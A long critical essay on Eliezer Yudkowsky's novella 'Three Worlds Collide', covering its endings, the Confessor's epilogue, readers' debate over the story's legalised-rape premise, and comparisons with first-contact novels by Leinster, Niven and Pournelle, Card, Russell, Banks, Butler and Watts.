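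Defenders of the True Ending like it because it rescues almost everybody. One commenter said that the only losers were the Superhappies, who couldn't "save" the humans. Others replied that the billions at Huygens lost too, as did the human children who would go on suffering for a philosophy they didn't share. Yudkowsky said the Superhappies were as nice as aliens could be while remaining irrevocably opposed to human values, and noted that some of his readers agreed with the Superhappies' arguments.

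A reader who disliked both endings raised an objection the crew should have considered. The crew members kill billions of their own people to avoid being changed by force, yet they destroy Huygens rather than the nova so that the Superhappies can change the Babyeaters by force. Nobody aboard questions this. They could answer that the Babyeaters are killing children and humans aren't, and most readers would accept that, but the Lady 3rd would reply that the crew has just killed most of the children on a planet.

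### Pressing the button

The epilogue, *Atonement*, takes place in the nine minutes before the blast reaches the ship. Other ships full of children are stranded at the starline because they waited to load one more child. The officers joke about what to buy with worthless money.

The Confessor tells the crew that at seventeen he raped and murdered a girl, and enjoyed it. He wonders whether what he is doing now makes up for it. When the Engineer points out that they have just killed fifteen billion people, he says that this is the amusing part. He says that the decent officer who dropped the bomb on Hiroshima killed perhaps seventy thousand people, but would have broken down long before that if he had needed to cut their throats one at a time. Killing with a knife affects the killer, a gun less so, and a button hardly at all, especially if he is proud of protecting his tribe. When the Lord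 Pilot asks whether he means that they did wrong, he says no, only that "right or wrong, the belief is all it takes". The Engineer, who has just destroyed his home planet, wishes that the blast would hurry up. The Lady Sensory suggests that the Confessor could stun him, but the Engineer refuses, because if hurting is such a crime, the Superhappies are right.

Psychologists have found some support for what the Confessor says about buttons. Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) asked people about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone drops a heavy man from a footbridge into its path. Of those asked, 31 per cent approved of pushing him by hand. About 60 per cent approved of using a switch to open a trapdoor under him, whether the switch was beside him or far away. People objected more to using their own muscles on the victim, so the Confessor seems to be right about the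 button but not about the distance.

The crew's best evidence that they chose well is how certain they felt, and his argument weakens it. The Lord Pilot says that something inside him screamed so loudly that there was no room for anything else until humanity was safe, but he would have felt the same if he had been wrong. The officers had also spent a day watching films of Babyeater children dying, while they never see anyone at Huygens except the President and her Confessor, and they switch off the display when the star erupts.

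But reluctance to use a knife is no more reliable. A surgeon helps her patients by learning to ignore it, and if destroying Huygens was right, it would still have been right for someone too squeamish to do it. Readers' feelings can mislead them too. Yudkowsky describes the end of the old humanity through the eyes of a man in tears, and the end of Huygens mostly through numbers, so someone who finds the True Ending easier to bear should ask whether they still would if he had set the tearful scene at Huygens instead.

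## Why does the story's future humanity accept what its readers condemn?

A law that made non-consensual sex legal nearly drove the Confessor's generation to overthrow the government. In the fourth part of the story, the Confessor asks Akon whether he knows that it was once a crime. Akon has heard of "the Prohibition", a name that recalls the American ban on alcohol, and supposes everyone was glad when it ended. He thinks flirting must have been boring when a man knew that the woman he was teasing couldn't legally force him to have sex.

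The Confessor explains that the people who remembered the old Earth still controlled much of the world's capital, and that they thought the future had gone wrong when their children legalised rape. Akon asks if they were really such prudes. The Confessor answers that they were remembering a disaster, and that no words could make Akon understand it. Trying not to smile, Akon asks how much he lost in the prediction markets by betting against legalisation. The Confessor gives up and says Akon must now know why a man like him can never make decisions for humankind. Akon does know, from a hint of wrongness he can't explain.

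Akon isn't callous, since he has just been worrying about the child with the broken finger. One reader congratulated Yudkowsky on letting people identify with the humans for three instalments before showing them this.

### Shock on purpose

Yudkowsky had explained the idea behind the scene a few weeks earlier, in two posts from January 2009. In *Eutopia is Scary* he imagined bringing Benjamin Franklin to the present. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but much of it would still disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky thought a good future would affect us the same way, so a writer whose future seems entirely comfortable to us has probably just described the present with better machines.

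*Building Weirdtopia* turns this into an exercise. Yudkowsky wrote that utopias and dystopias both confirm the moral views a reader already has, so he asked for a third kind of society, a weirdtopia, which looks wrong at first and may turn out to be better. In his science example, everybody in the utopia reads good popular science books, governments in the dystopia ban stem-cell research, and people in the weirdtopia keep scientific knowledge secret so that everyone can have the pleasure of discovering it. He left other subjects, including sex, for readers to attempt. He also warned that our existing moral views are not all wrong and that strange ideas are not all good.

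Akon's society is a weirdtopia, but its law is harder to understand than the secrecy in the science example. We can see why somebody might want to keep science secret, even if we wouldn't. The only thing Akon says in favour of his law is that it makes flirting more exciting.

Yudkowsky ended the instalment with a reminder that it was fiction. In real life, he wrote, continuing after someone says no is rape whether or not they resist, and he agreed that society should draw the line there. He also called it a federal felony in the United States, which oversimplifies the law, since states prosecute most rapes and their definitions vary.

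### What took over the comments

Other parts of the same conversation are at least as disturbing. The Confessor predicts that people would get used to the deaths of the Babyeaters' children, and one reader said this had made him notice how many excuses he makes for himself. But readers mostly discussed Akon's law. Yudkowsky said the reaction was "not as good as I hoped", though less bad than he had feared.

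A reader posting as Michael_E_Sullivan2 quoted that remark and objected to the choice of example. He wrote that it was bound to make many women uncomfortable and that some would understandably find it hard to treat as a pure hypothesis, while the typical male reader would be shocked but could go on theorising. He was sure that someone could invent a premise with the opposite effect, but of the several men he had seen propose shocking futures on blogs, none had ever chosen one like that. He also noticed that nobody who identified herself as a woman had yet commented.

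A woman then commented that science fiction was full of ideas about sex without jealousy or commitment, and that these told her more about the people who wrote it than about any likely future. She wished Yudkowsky had thought about how men have used rape to torture and dominate women before he put it in "a badly explained line". In reply to one of his explanations, she said he had used a loaded word without giving it context in the story, so readers had to scroll through the comments to learn what he meant.

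Her criticism is stronger than Sullivan's because it doesn't depend on who is uncomfortable. A writer can reasonably upset people, but readers associate the word "rape" with violence and fear. Either Yudkowsky meant something without them and chose a misleading word, or he meant to include them and needed to explain Akon's smile much more than he did.

Some readers found hints that men were now the ones at risk. Akon wears lipstick, and when he imagines the law at work, the woman is the one who acts. But a reversal would still leave people at risk, and Akon seems not to know that the risk ever fell mainly on women. One reader suggested that men could have felt the force of the objection if Yudkowsky had pointed out that the law would allow men to rape men. Readers would then stop picturing a world in which only women had to defend themselves.

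### Where the boundary might be

Yudkowsky told readers that he imagined a society that had moved the boundaries of consent rather than abolished them. People would still share some things, perhaps including a kiss, only with someone they had chosen. Forcing a kiss on somebody might then be a serious violation, but without the threat of injury and death that rape carries now. He compared it to posting a naked photograph of someone on the internet. He added that he hadn't written any of this into the story, so readers were free to interpret it for themselves.

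His account rests on the idea that people have a sexual self, a part of who they are that others may approach only by invitation. One participant in a later discussion compared this to being vegan. A vegan who is secretly fed meat may feel violated even if the meat would otherwise have been thrown away and no animal suffered for it. What people include in this part of themselves varies. In nineteenth-century England, upper-class people thought it improper to start a conversation with a stranger without a formal introduction.

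Participants repeatedly compared sex to conversation, because we let strangers talk to us without asking first and would lose a lot if we didn't. But another participant noticed that the comparison combines two changes. A society can change what people may do by default, so that asking for sex is no more remarkable than asking the time. It can also let people carry on after a clear refusal. We let strangers tap us on the shoulder, but if a woman has told a man not to touch her, the same tap may be an assault. Akon's society could make the first change and still respect every refusal. The crime the Confessor remembers and the one Yudkowsky's closing note describes both involve ignoring a refusal.

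Physical force weakens the comparison with conversation. Years later, a reader pointed out that we can speak to people without their consent because sound reaches them without anyone having to hold them down. A law that let people have sex with someone who was trying to leave would also have to let them use violence, or forbid that person to resist.

Readers also found practical problems. They asked whether you could stop a rival from reaching a meeting by accosting him in the corridor, what would happen if twelve people, or a hundred, wanted the same person at once, and how celebrities would get anything done. The most sensible proposal was that everyone carry a small security robot able to repel any attack. The law could then be very permissive, because anybody who didn't want to take part would be safe. But consent would be better protected in that society than it is today, with the robots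 doing the work of the police.

This is a problem for everyone who tried to make the law acceptable. If nobody in Akon's world is hurt, frightened or overpowered, readers may have no moral disagreement with him, only confusion over a word. One commenter complained that such explanations left nothing to be shocked by. If people are overpowered, readers have reason to be shocked, but little reason to think the society is good. Yudkowsky's suggestion about kissing falls between the two and is probably the best explanation available, since it describes people who still mind being violated but have come to mind different things.

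### The other story

In November 2009, when LessWrong collected questions for Yudkowsky to answer on video, a reader asked what purpose the law served in the story. Other participants replied with a summary of what he had already said. He had not intended the law as a plot point, or even as an important part of the setting. He had admitted in the original thread to a hidden motive, which was that he had an entirely different story in mind. According to one participant, he was testing how readers would react, and was unwilling to say more because they reacted so badly.

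Another participant defended the silence, arguing that more detailed predictions are less likely to be true, so a writer might leave gaps on purpose to make a future feel large and strange. The reader who had asked the question replied that an author still has to know what is in the gaps. She would forgive a weak setting if it weren't the point of the story, didn't have to support the point and didn't distract from it, but she found this one distracting. Yudkowsky said that she might be overanalysing, because he wrote his online fiction quickly and had never worked out the detail he would want before sending a story to a magazine.

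A sceptic in the same discussion proposed a "backpedal ratio", the length of an explanation divided by the length of the passage it explains. He thought the defenders' ratio was about as high as for people who argue that the Old Testament has nothing against homosexuality. He said that anyone can make an outlandish remark sound harmless, given enough space. Yudkowsky, who grew up in Orthodox Judaism, said that the ratio did seem important to him when people explain what others meant. It is a stronger objection to the readers who defended him by proposing robots and altered biology than to his own comments, since an author knows what he had in mind.

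In 2013, MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Interlude with the Confessor*, reopened the chapter for discussion. The only comment came from a reader called Edmund, who asked Yudkowsky whether his thinking about consent had changed, whether the chapter affected men and women differently, and whether it would be better to discuss the law at more length or leave it out. Other later readers cited the law as an argument against the story's humans. One who sided with the Superhappies wrote that humans who had legalised rape were hardly moral themselves.

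### Progress or drift?

The change in Akon's society is the reverse of the one real societies have gone through. For much of American history, as Fischel (2025) describes, rape law did little for enslaved women, single women or women considered unchaste. Prosecutors had to show that the victim had resisted to the utmost, or nearly so. Women's groups challenged the laws on sex and marriage throughout the nineteenth century, but these requirements mostly lasted until the middle of the twentieth. Fischel thinks that one of the law's main purposes was to deliver white girls to their husbands as virgins. In England, a husband generally could not be guilty of raping his wife until 1991, so the period that Akon calls the Prohibition had barely begun when Yudkowsky wrote the story less than twenty years later.

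Agreeing with the result of the real change doesn't show that it was progress, since Akon also agrees with the result of his society's change. A better test is how people came to change their minds. The laws Fischel describes survived partly because the people who made them were not the people they failed. Lawmakers learned something when those people eventually made themselves heard, whereas Akon's society has forgotten something. Akon once tried to read what people wrote on the internet in the Confessor's day and couldn't bear it, and he doubts that anyone else aboard could. People who can't stand to read about a danger are badly placed to judge whether it is safe to repeal the law against it.

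But a society can also drop a law because the danger has passed. We no longer quarantine ships for smallpox, and a young doctor who finds the old practice quaint has not lost any values. The Confessor says that by then Earth had few wars and little hunger, and that the whole planet turned its attention to anything that threatened to go badly wrong. If his old friends bet on a catastrophe and lost, that is some evidence that their children were right about the consequences.

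The evidence depends on what the bets were about. Robin Hanson, whose ideas lie behind the story's markets, has proposed a form of government in which voters choose how to measure national welfare and traders predict which laws would raise it. The traders can discover that a law will reduce suffering or lengthen lives, but not that the measure has left something out. If the voters no longer counted a person's right to refuse, the Confessor could have been right even if he had lost every bet.

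Moral change also works differently when nobody dies of old age. New values can win by persuasion, although critics of progress sometimes say they win only because the people who held the old ones die. Dawn Baunach (2012) found that most of the growth in Americans' support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds. In the story, the old people gave up power without dying or changing their minds, under what the Confessor calls "the pact of immortality", and many of them became Confessors. He calls Akon's generation the world that his own wanted to create, but he doesn't say that anyone ever persuaded him about the law.

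On Yudkowsky's theory, whether the law is right depends on circumstances, such as whether anyone is hurt, but not on whether Akon's generation likes it. If technology had removed the harm, the same human standard could condemn the practice in 2009 and tolerate it five centuries later. If Akon's ancestors had heard arguments that would also have convinced the Confessor on reflection, the change would be progress in the fullest sense the theory allows. If changes in their brains or upbringing had simply made them stop caring, they would have begun to ask a slightly different question from the one humans asked before, as the Babyeaters do to a greater degree.

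Yudkowsky doesn't tell us which of these happened, but the Confessor's failure to find words suggests the last, since neither he nor Akon can show that the other is mistaken. A participant in the 2009 discussion, who described herself as asexual, makes this easier to imagine. She said that, apart from injuries and other risks, she had never understood why people thought rape so much worse than other assaults, and that Yudkowsky's remarks about a sexual self had helped her make sense of their reactions. But she also said she would report anyone who raped her, because people who won't respect others' preferences are dangerous. So even someone who doesn't share the feeling that Akon's generation lost can have a good reason to keep rape illegal.

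### The complaint against the Superhappies

Yudkowsky's critics also said that the law weakened the humans' case against the Superhappies. One reader argued that humanity had already given up the principle that people should not have things done to them against their will. He wrote that the Superhappies were about to do something to all of humanity against its will, but that they would do it gently, and human law already allowed worse. The Superhappies also show more regard for sexual consent than human law requires, since their first message asks whether the humans would like to have sex.

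Akon had appealed to choice when he told the Lady 3rd that humans had chosen to live as they do. He could try to defend himself by drawing the boundary elsewhere, so that strangers may touch him without permission but nobody may alter his brain without it. Yudkowsky's redrawn boundaries allow for this, but nothing Akon says to the Lady 3rd or the Confessor shows that he believes it. The people with the best complaint are those who never accepted the law, including the Confessor, and the children, who have had no say.

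Another reader thought the two changes were supposed to match. In his view, the law shows that people have already altered a human value, and this should horrify us for the same reasons as the Superhappies' further changes. We are to Akon as he is to the converted humans in the Normal Ending. Akon's people are kind, prosperous and glad of what they have become, but this doesn't reassure the Confessor, so Akon has no reason to be reassured when the Lady 3rd promises him the same. This is the most interesting defence of the scene because it gives the reader's disgust a role in the plot.

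But disgust can be a bad guide, and many readers never felt it towards the Superhappies. A reader who thinks Franklin would have been wrong to undo what shocked him in our world may conclude that Akon should ignore his own fears and accept the offer. The Confessor draws that lesson from his own experience, saying that the old remember too much disaster to steer, but he breaks his rule when the Superhappies make their offer. He might say that his descendants chose the law for themselves, while aliens were imposing the new terms. That difference is real, but it wouldn't comfort anyone in Akon's society who had opposed the law.

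## How do other stories about alien morality treat these questions?

An early commenter on *In Praise of Baby-Eating* enjoyed the novella but found little new in it. He noted that science fiction had often described aliens whose biology disturbs humans, and that game theory had figured in first-contact stories since Murray Leinster's "First Contact" (1945). He was right about the set-up, but earlier writers usually gave their characters a way out that Yudkowsky's characters don't have.

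In Leinster's story, a human ship meets an alien one in the Crab Nebula, and neither crew dares to leave because the other might follow it home. The humans decide to propose that the crews swap ships after stripping them of star maps and tracking equipment, and find that the aliens have the same plan. A human officer later reports that he and his alien counterpart spent the remaining time telling each other dirty jokes. The two crews want the same things and lack only a reason to trust each other. Akon's crew solves this problem on the first day, when it and the Babyeaters both hold their fire, and its real difficulties begin when it reads what the Babyeaters have sent.

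### Aliens who would change if they could

Yudkowsky took the name of his Alderson drive from *The Mote in God's Eye* (1974), by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. They built the novel's setting so carefully that they published an article in 1976 on how they had done it, as *First Contact Goes Awry* (2019) recounts. In the novel, a human empire detects a craft that has crossed 35 light years on a light sail. Lord Roderick Blaine accidentally kills its pilot while trying to intercept it. Reason's *Science Fiction* treats this as the start of the trouble. An expedition then visits the pilot's people, whom humans call Moties. They are friendly, want an alliance, and are ahead of humans in everything except interstellar travel. The expedition has to advise the empire on whether the Moties are a threat, and Fantasy Literature's *The Mote in God's Eye by Larry Niven & Jerry Pournelle* describes the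 difficulty as working out whether their intentions are pure.

The Moties are hiding the fact that they die if they go too long without bearing young. Their numbers therefore always outgrow their planet. They fight over what is left, their civilisation collapses, and the survivors start again. This has happened so often that they build museums to help the next civilisation recover. Any family that managed to limit its births would lose to families that hadn't. They call anyone who thinks the problem has a solution Crazy Eddie, after a figure in their legends.

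Once the humans find out, they consider exterminating the Moties but instead station warships at the one point where a ship from that system can enter human space. This resembles the Lord Pilot's plan to destroy the star at the nova, since it keeps humans safe by abandoning the other species to its suffering. But a blockade, unlike the destruction of a star, can be reversed. In the sequel, *The Gripping Hand* (1993), human scientists produce a modified parasite that lets a Motie live without breeding, and the two species can begin to deal with each other differently.

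Niven and Pournelle's view of overpopulation comes from Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than resources unless war, famine or plague checks it. In 1803 he added that people might check it themselves through "moral restraint". According to SF Encyclopedia's *Overpopulation*, Malthus had little faith in this, and most modern science-fiction writers agree with him. The Babyeaters are an odd exception, because they solved the Moties' problem by punishing anyone who spared a child, and they continued to do so after learning to bear one child at a time.

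The main difference between the Moties of *The Mote in God's Eye* and the Babyeaters is that the Moties don't value overpopulation or war, so a cure would give them something they already want. The novel is about a conflict of interests, which better medicine could end. In Yudkowsky's story, the Babyeaters have the medicine from the start and turn it down.

Critics have objected more to Niven and Pournelle's humans than to their aliens. In a reader's review of *The Mote in God's Eye*, thegooddoctor (2021) mentions that the critic David Pringle called the novel "politically unpleasant", and attributes this to the monarchy in the book. A better reason to object is that the empire sterilises human planets that refuse to join it, which its officers regard as sad but necessary. People who accept this may not be the best judges of whether a species is too dangerous to live beside, and nobody from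 outside the empire checks their decision.

### A killing that was meant as an honour

In Orson Scott Card's *Speaker for the Dead* (1986), human colonists live near small forest-dwelling aliens they call piggies. The colonists find Pipo, a scientist who has spent years befriending the piggies, dead in the grass, cut open with his organs laid out around him. Years later the piggies kill his son Libo in the same way. The colonists know that the piggies had once done this to another piggy, and that a tree had grown from his body.

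Andrew Wiggin, better known as Ender, comes to the planet to speak about the dead, which means telling the whole truth about how someone lived. He discovers that a male piggy whose friends kill him in this way takes root and becomes a thinking tree, able to father children. This is the highest honour piggies can give. They had asked each man to give it to a piggy friend, and when he refused, the friend gave it to him instead. They are appalled to learn that humans simply die. Ender agrees a treaty with them and seals it by planting a piggy who has asked for it.

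Card's piggies have much the same values as the colonists. They want to reward their friends, they don't want to murder anyone, and they were wrong about human biology. So the disagreement disappears when both sides know the facts, as people who believe in moral convergence would expect. But this depends on the piggies' third life, as trees, being real. If they only believed in it, Ender would have had to tell them that they had been killing one another for nothing.

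One of Watts's readers wanted the novella to end this way, and suggested that the aliens might have a secret doctrine under which every child they eat goes straight to Crystal Babyeater Heaven. A second reader replied that the first had forgotten the archive and the treatise, where the crew learned that the parents feel intense sympathy for the children's pain. Yudkowsky included both documents so that Akon's crew couldn't go on hoping for an explanation.

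Card's scale of foreignness runs from strangers of our own world to *raman* (aliens we recognise as people) and finally *varelse* (aliens we can't converse with). His characters expect war only with varelse. The Babyeaters don't fit this scale, because the humans talk to them, understand them and admire their honour, but still can't bear to leave them alone.

Card leaves one horror in place even after everyone understands it. Piggy females conceive when they are barely more than infants, and their young eat their way out of them. One of the humans wants to save these mothers. Ender stops her, saying that the humans came to share a world with the piggies, not to attack the root of their lives, and that the piggies can decide for themselves in a few centuries, when they know enough to make the change. In Yudkowsky's novella, the Master of Fandom might have made the same argument, but the Lady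 Sensory slaps him before he can. Ender's position is easier to accept because the little mothers don't argue or beg, and Card doesn't spend long on them.

The novelist John Kessel argued in *Creating the Innocent Killer* (2004) that Card's Ender books judge people almost entirely by their intentions, so that a character who means well can do terrible things and remain innocent. The Babyeaters are innocent by that standard, since they love their children and kill them for what they sincerely think is good. But the officers are deciding whether to stop the killing, not whom to blame, and the parents' good intentions don't make stopping it any less urgent for the children.

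In Mary Doria Russell's *The Sparrow* (1996), a Jesuit expedition to the planet Rakhat finds two intelligent species, one of which, the Jana'ata, breeds and eats the other, the Runa. The plot reverses Card's, because the visitors misunderstand a great deal, but once they understand, the eating turns out to be as bad as it looked. The reader who listed the book among the novella's forerunners said that the Runa serve as food willingly. They do seem to, until the visitors teach them to plant gardens. The better-fed Runa have more babies than the Jana'ata allow, soldiers come to kill the extra babies, and many Runa die when a human urges them to resist. In the sequel, *Children of God* (1998), the Runa rise up and nearly exterminate the Jana'ata.

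The Runa can rebel because they remain Runa all their lives. A Babyeater child who survives the winnowing grows into an adult who takes part in it, so nobody is left to speak for the victims. This makes an outside rescue more tempting than on Rakhat, but also harder to finish.

Iain M. Banks treats the subject as black comedy in *The Algebraist* (2004). His Dwellers float in the atmospheres of gas giants, live for up to billions of years and hunt their own young for sport. Human scholars who visit to study their libraries dislike the hunts but do nothing about them. Nobody in the novel claims that the hunts are right by Dweller standards. The humans hold back because they would lose a fight with the Dwellers, who turn out to have weapons that can annihilate an invading fleet.

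### Rescuers who insist on merging

Octavia Butler's Xenogenesis trilogy, *Dawn* (1987), *Adulthood Rites* (1988) and *Imago* (1989), comes closest to the second half of the novella. After a nuclear war kills most of humanity, the Oankali, aliens covered in sensory tentacles, pick up the survivors, heal them, keep them asleep for about two and a half centuries and make the Earth habitable again. The Oankali live by trading genes with other species, remaking themselves each time, and now want to trade with humans. Human cancers fascinate them because the same kind of cell growth could regenerate limbs. In return, humans will lose their diseases and live much longer. But they will be able to have children only with the Oankali, who make those who refuse infertile.

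The Oankali think that humans are both intelligent and hierarchical, and that this combination will eventually lead any purely human society to destroy itself. So they see the merger as a rescue as well as a trade, as the Lady 3rd sees hers. Butler said in interviews that politicians' talk in the 1980s about winning a nuclear war had started her thinking about humans in this way.

They also have a third sex, the ooloi, who link their partners' nervous systems and give them enormous pleasure. When an ooloi named Nikanj approaches a man and he says no, it acts on his body's response instead. Later it makes the heroine, Lilith Iyapo, pregnant without asking her, because it judges that she is ready but could never say so. It may be right about what she wants. She is horrified anyway, and she goes on to love the children.

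Critics have disagreed about the Oankali. In *Primate Visions* (1989), the feminist theorist Donna Haraway admired *Dawn* as a story about survival that gives up the wish for children who are copies of their parents. Cathy Peppers, in a 1995 essay on the trilogy's origin stories, found the history of American slavery among them, with Lilith in the position of a woman who bears children for the people who control her. The text supports both readings, and Butler doesn't settle between them. The Superhappies divide readers in the same way, although Yudkowsky had a settled view of his own. One reader of the novella recommended Xenogenesis instead, calling it a better story and arguing that a species that refuses to change has reached a dead end.

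In Butler's second volume, the Oankali let humans who refuse the merger live apart from them, which no one in the novella proposes to the Superhappies. Lilith's son Akin, who is part human and part Oankali, spends much of his childhood among these humans. He comes to think that they deserve a future of their own, though he shares the Oankali's belief that it will end badly. He persuades the Oankali to restore the fertility of those who want it and let them settle Mars. Most of the Oankali think this is cruel because they expect the colony to grow for generations and then die in another war.

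The Oankali have a stronger case for interfering than the Superhappies do, because the humans in Butler's books have just destroyed their own world, while Akon's people live for centuries, rarely fight and are mostly content. If the Oankali can still let the refusers go, it is hard to see why the Superhappies couldn't. The Lady 3rd would object that children on Mars would suffer without having chosen to, but the Oankali make nearly the same argument before Akin wins them over. He succeeds because he has lived among both humans and Oankali, and a single conversation over a video link can't provide that experience.

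### Intelligence with nobody inside

Three years before he praised the novella, Peter Watts published *Blindsight* (2006), in which the aliens may have no values at all. After thousands of probes photograph the Earth, a human crew travels to the edge of the solar system to find out who sent them. The crew meets a huge vessel that calls itself Rorschach and chats in fluent English, but their linguist concludes that it doesn't understand a word. It works like the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for matching symbols, and people outside think he speaks the language.

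The creatures aboard, called scramblers, solve difficult problems without being conscious. The crew captures two and hurts them until they respond to its tests, and some of the crew wonder whether scramblers can suffer. Siri Keeton, the narrator, finally works out why the aliens are hostile. Human speech is full of references to selves and feelings, which mean nothing to a mind that has neither. Such a mind would waste effort decoding the speech, so it would take it for an attack. A scrambler would have taken the Babyeaters' two megabytes of verse about why one ought to eat one's children for an attack too.

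The crew's ship destroys itself and Rorschach, and Keeton drifts home alone, unsure whether conscious people still run the Earth. There is no settlement because the scramblers have nothing to negotiate about. Watts's novel suggests that morality may be a local by-product of consciousness, and that consciousness may be an inefficient trait that better-designed minds do without. The critic Steven Shaviro devoted a chapter to the novel in *Discognition* (2016), a book about what sentience is if so much thinking can happen without it.

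Under the Superhappies' terms, infants in the merged civilisation would scream and run without being conscious. The second of Watts's readers, DB Ellis, compared them to the aliens in *Blindsight*. Watts's crew can't be certain that its captives feel nothing, and Akon would have to take the Lady 3rd's word about the infants. If she were mistaken, all three species would be eating conscious infants, as the Babyeaters do now.

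### What can a story prove?

Card's readers may conclude that people who understand each other will find a way to live together, while Yudkowsky's may conclude that understanding can leave them just as far apart. Both authors invented their aliens, so neither story is evidence of which outcome is more common.

Yudkowsky had made this point himself in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people first asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. A novelist has to pick one outcome, even when a forecaster would spread her belief over many. Yudkowsky imagined a more honest adventure story, whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus found at Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

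He also explained why it is a mistake to start from a film and ask whether it will come true. Suppose a detailed scenario is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities. Each bit of evidence halves the number remaining, so we would need 98 bits to narrow them to four, few enough to discuss individually. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is treating that scenario as one of the final four without having the 98 bits of evidence.

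Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely but tends to make it more convincing. *Truth from Fiction* (2010), a blog post about science fiction, illustrates this with a Cold War study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations with the Soviet Union than that the United States would break off relations for any reason. The first cannot be more likely, because it is one of the ways the second could happen. Labelling a story as fiction may not make it much less persuasive. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported in 2000 that readers who became more absorbed in a story about a murder in a shopping mall held beliefs closer to those the story implied, whether or not it was labelled as fiction.

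Before Yudkowsky had finished publishing the novella, one reader wrote that the story had made him agree with Yudkowsky more and that this seemed to be a sign of manipulation. Robin Hanson added that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can shift them by choosing which dilemmas readers consider and in what order. He saw no reason to expect Yudkowsky's choices to lead to better beliefs than any other novelist's, and said he would rather read philosophers who make their arguments explicit.

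Yudkowsky's *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (February 2009) is his reply. He said he had published the explicit arguments first and had made the Superhappies' case as attractive as he could. He also thought that stories can do something abstract argument can't, as when *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel about slavery, let its readers feel what it is like when an owner sells your husband. On his theory, sympathy is part of the standard by which humans judge right and wrong, so he called the novel a valid argument against slavery as well as an effective one. He thought abstractions were, if anything, easier to abuse than stories, because it is easier to say that slavery is good for the slave than to write a believable story in which it is.

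There is historical evidence against that last claim. Within months of Stowe's novel, Southern writers published replies full of contented slaves and kindly masters, and some sold well. Readers of these replies seem to have found them believable.

Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, also rejected the main claim in the comments on *Moral Truth in Fiction*. He argued that we can't infer that a policy is wrong from our sympathy for someone it hurts. A novel about a girl who dies in a sweatshop could be as moving as Stowe's, but whether to ban sweatshops also depends on what would happen to the other workers, and few people write novels about that. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought fiction shouldn't count as evidence or argument at all. In his view, it directs our attention to a question, which we then answer from what we already know.

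Alexander seems to be right that one sympathetic case can't decide a policy. But people who defended slavery had often failed to consider what it was like for the slaves, and a novel could show them. Hanson doubted that it changed many slaveholders' minds, and suspected that readers mostly learn from such books which way fashionable opinion is moving.

The Babyeaters make Yudkowsky's claim look stranger than he may have intended. They have art and stories, and a gifted Babyeater could write a novel about a parent who nearly gives way to mercy but finds the strength to eat the children. The novel would move Babyeater readers by appealing to feelings that are part of their own moral standard, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning it would be a valid argument about the question that Babyeaters ask. A story can therefore help readers find out what they care about, but it can't show them that anyone else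 ought to care about it.

### Who chose the options?

In *The Moral Psychology of Fiction*, Gregory Currie asks how readers can learn from fiction when most of it is false and they know it. Philosophers' own examples are invented too. Nobody has ever pushed a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, but philosophers don't dismiss the case for that reason. A thought experiment fixes the facts so that we can see how our judgement depends on one of them. In *Introductory Dispute Concerning Science Fiction*, De Cruz, De Smedt and Schwitzgebel (2020) defend fiction as philosophy through an invented conversation in a hotel bar, where one of them complains that the conversation never happened. De Smedt and De Cruz had argued earlier that long stories can show better than short thought experiments what an idea would mean in practice, because they involve readers' feelings and include details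 that a philosopher would leave out.

An author can also use details to favour one side unfairly. One reader complained that the two endings weren't a fair comparison, because the True Ending got two instalments, with clever tricks in the markets and new sides to the characters, while the Normal Ending got one rather dull instalment about how miserable everyone was. To this reader, it felt like an announcement that "this is the future that we don't want".

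Another reader, posting as Tyrrell, asked why we should conclude that escaping the Superhappies was worth fifteen billion lives at Huygens but not worth destroying Earth. He wrote that neither the story nor the essays before it gave an argument for putting the line there. He also warned that readers who disliked the ending might blame the methods of reasoning that the characters claim to use.

Yudkowsky chose the probabilities in the story as well as the characters' options. The star explodes on schedule, and the cover-up, the lie and the warning all work. The President of Huygens doubts that a ship can destroy a star, which for her is a question of probability, but the narrator already knows the answer. Some readers refused to accept the numbers. One insisted that nobody would settle fifteen billion people in a frontier system. This reader also argued that the ship must have been a flotilla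 that sent messengers home, so the victims had never been in much danger. Another agreed that a superior entity was tricking the crew by introducing two alien species on one day, and said that entity was Yudkowsky.

Resisting the premises is somewhat justified here, though it is often a way to avoid a hard question. A thought experiment about whether it is ever right to kill some people to save others from being changed can use any numbers. But judging whether this crew was right requires knowing the chance that the Superhappies will find another way in, and the novella doesn't give one.

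Yudkowsky once gave a good test for this kind of bias. People on a mailing list were arguing about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, argued his side with a short story about the torture victim. Yudkowsky answered that the proper reply was an equally brief story about each speck, and tried to send the list a thousand lines that each read "dust speck". By the same rule, readers who cried for Akon on his balcony should also imagine the people at Huygens, one at a time, before they decide which ending is sadder.

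Reading the novella alongside the others corrects for some of this, because each author sets up the facts differently. Someone who would leave the piggies alone but rescue the Babyeater children can ask whether the reason is the third life or only that Card's victims don't beg. Someone who hates the Superhappies' offer but could accept the Oankali's after the Mars settlement objects more to having no exit than to being changed. These comparisons don't teach readers anything about aliens, and someone who read the books in a different order might answer differently, as Hanson feared.
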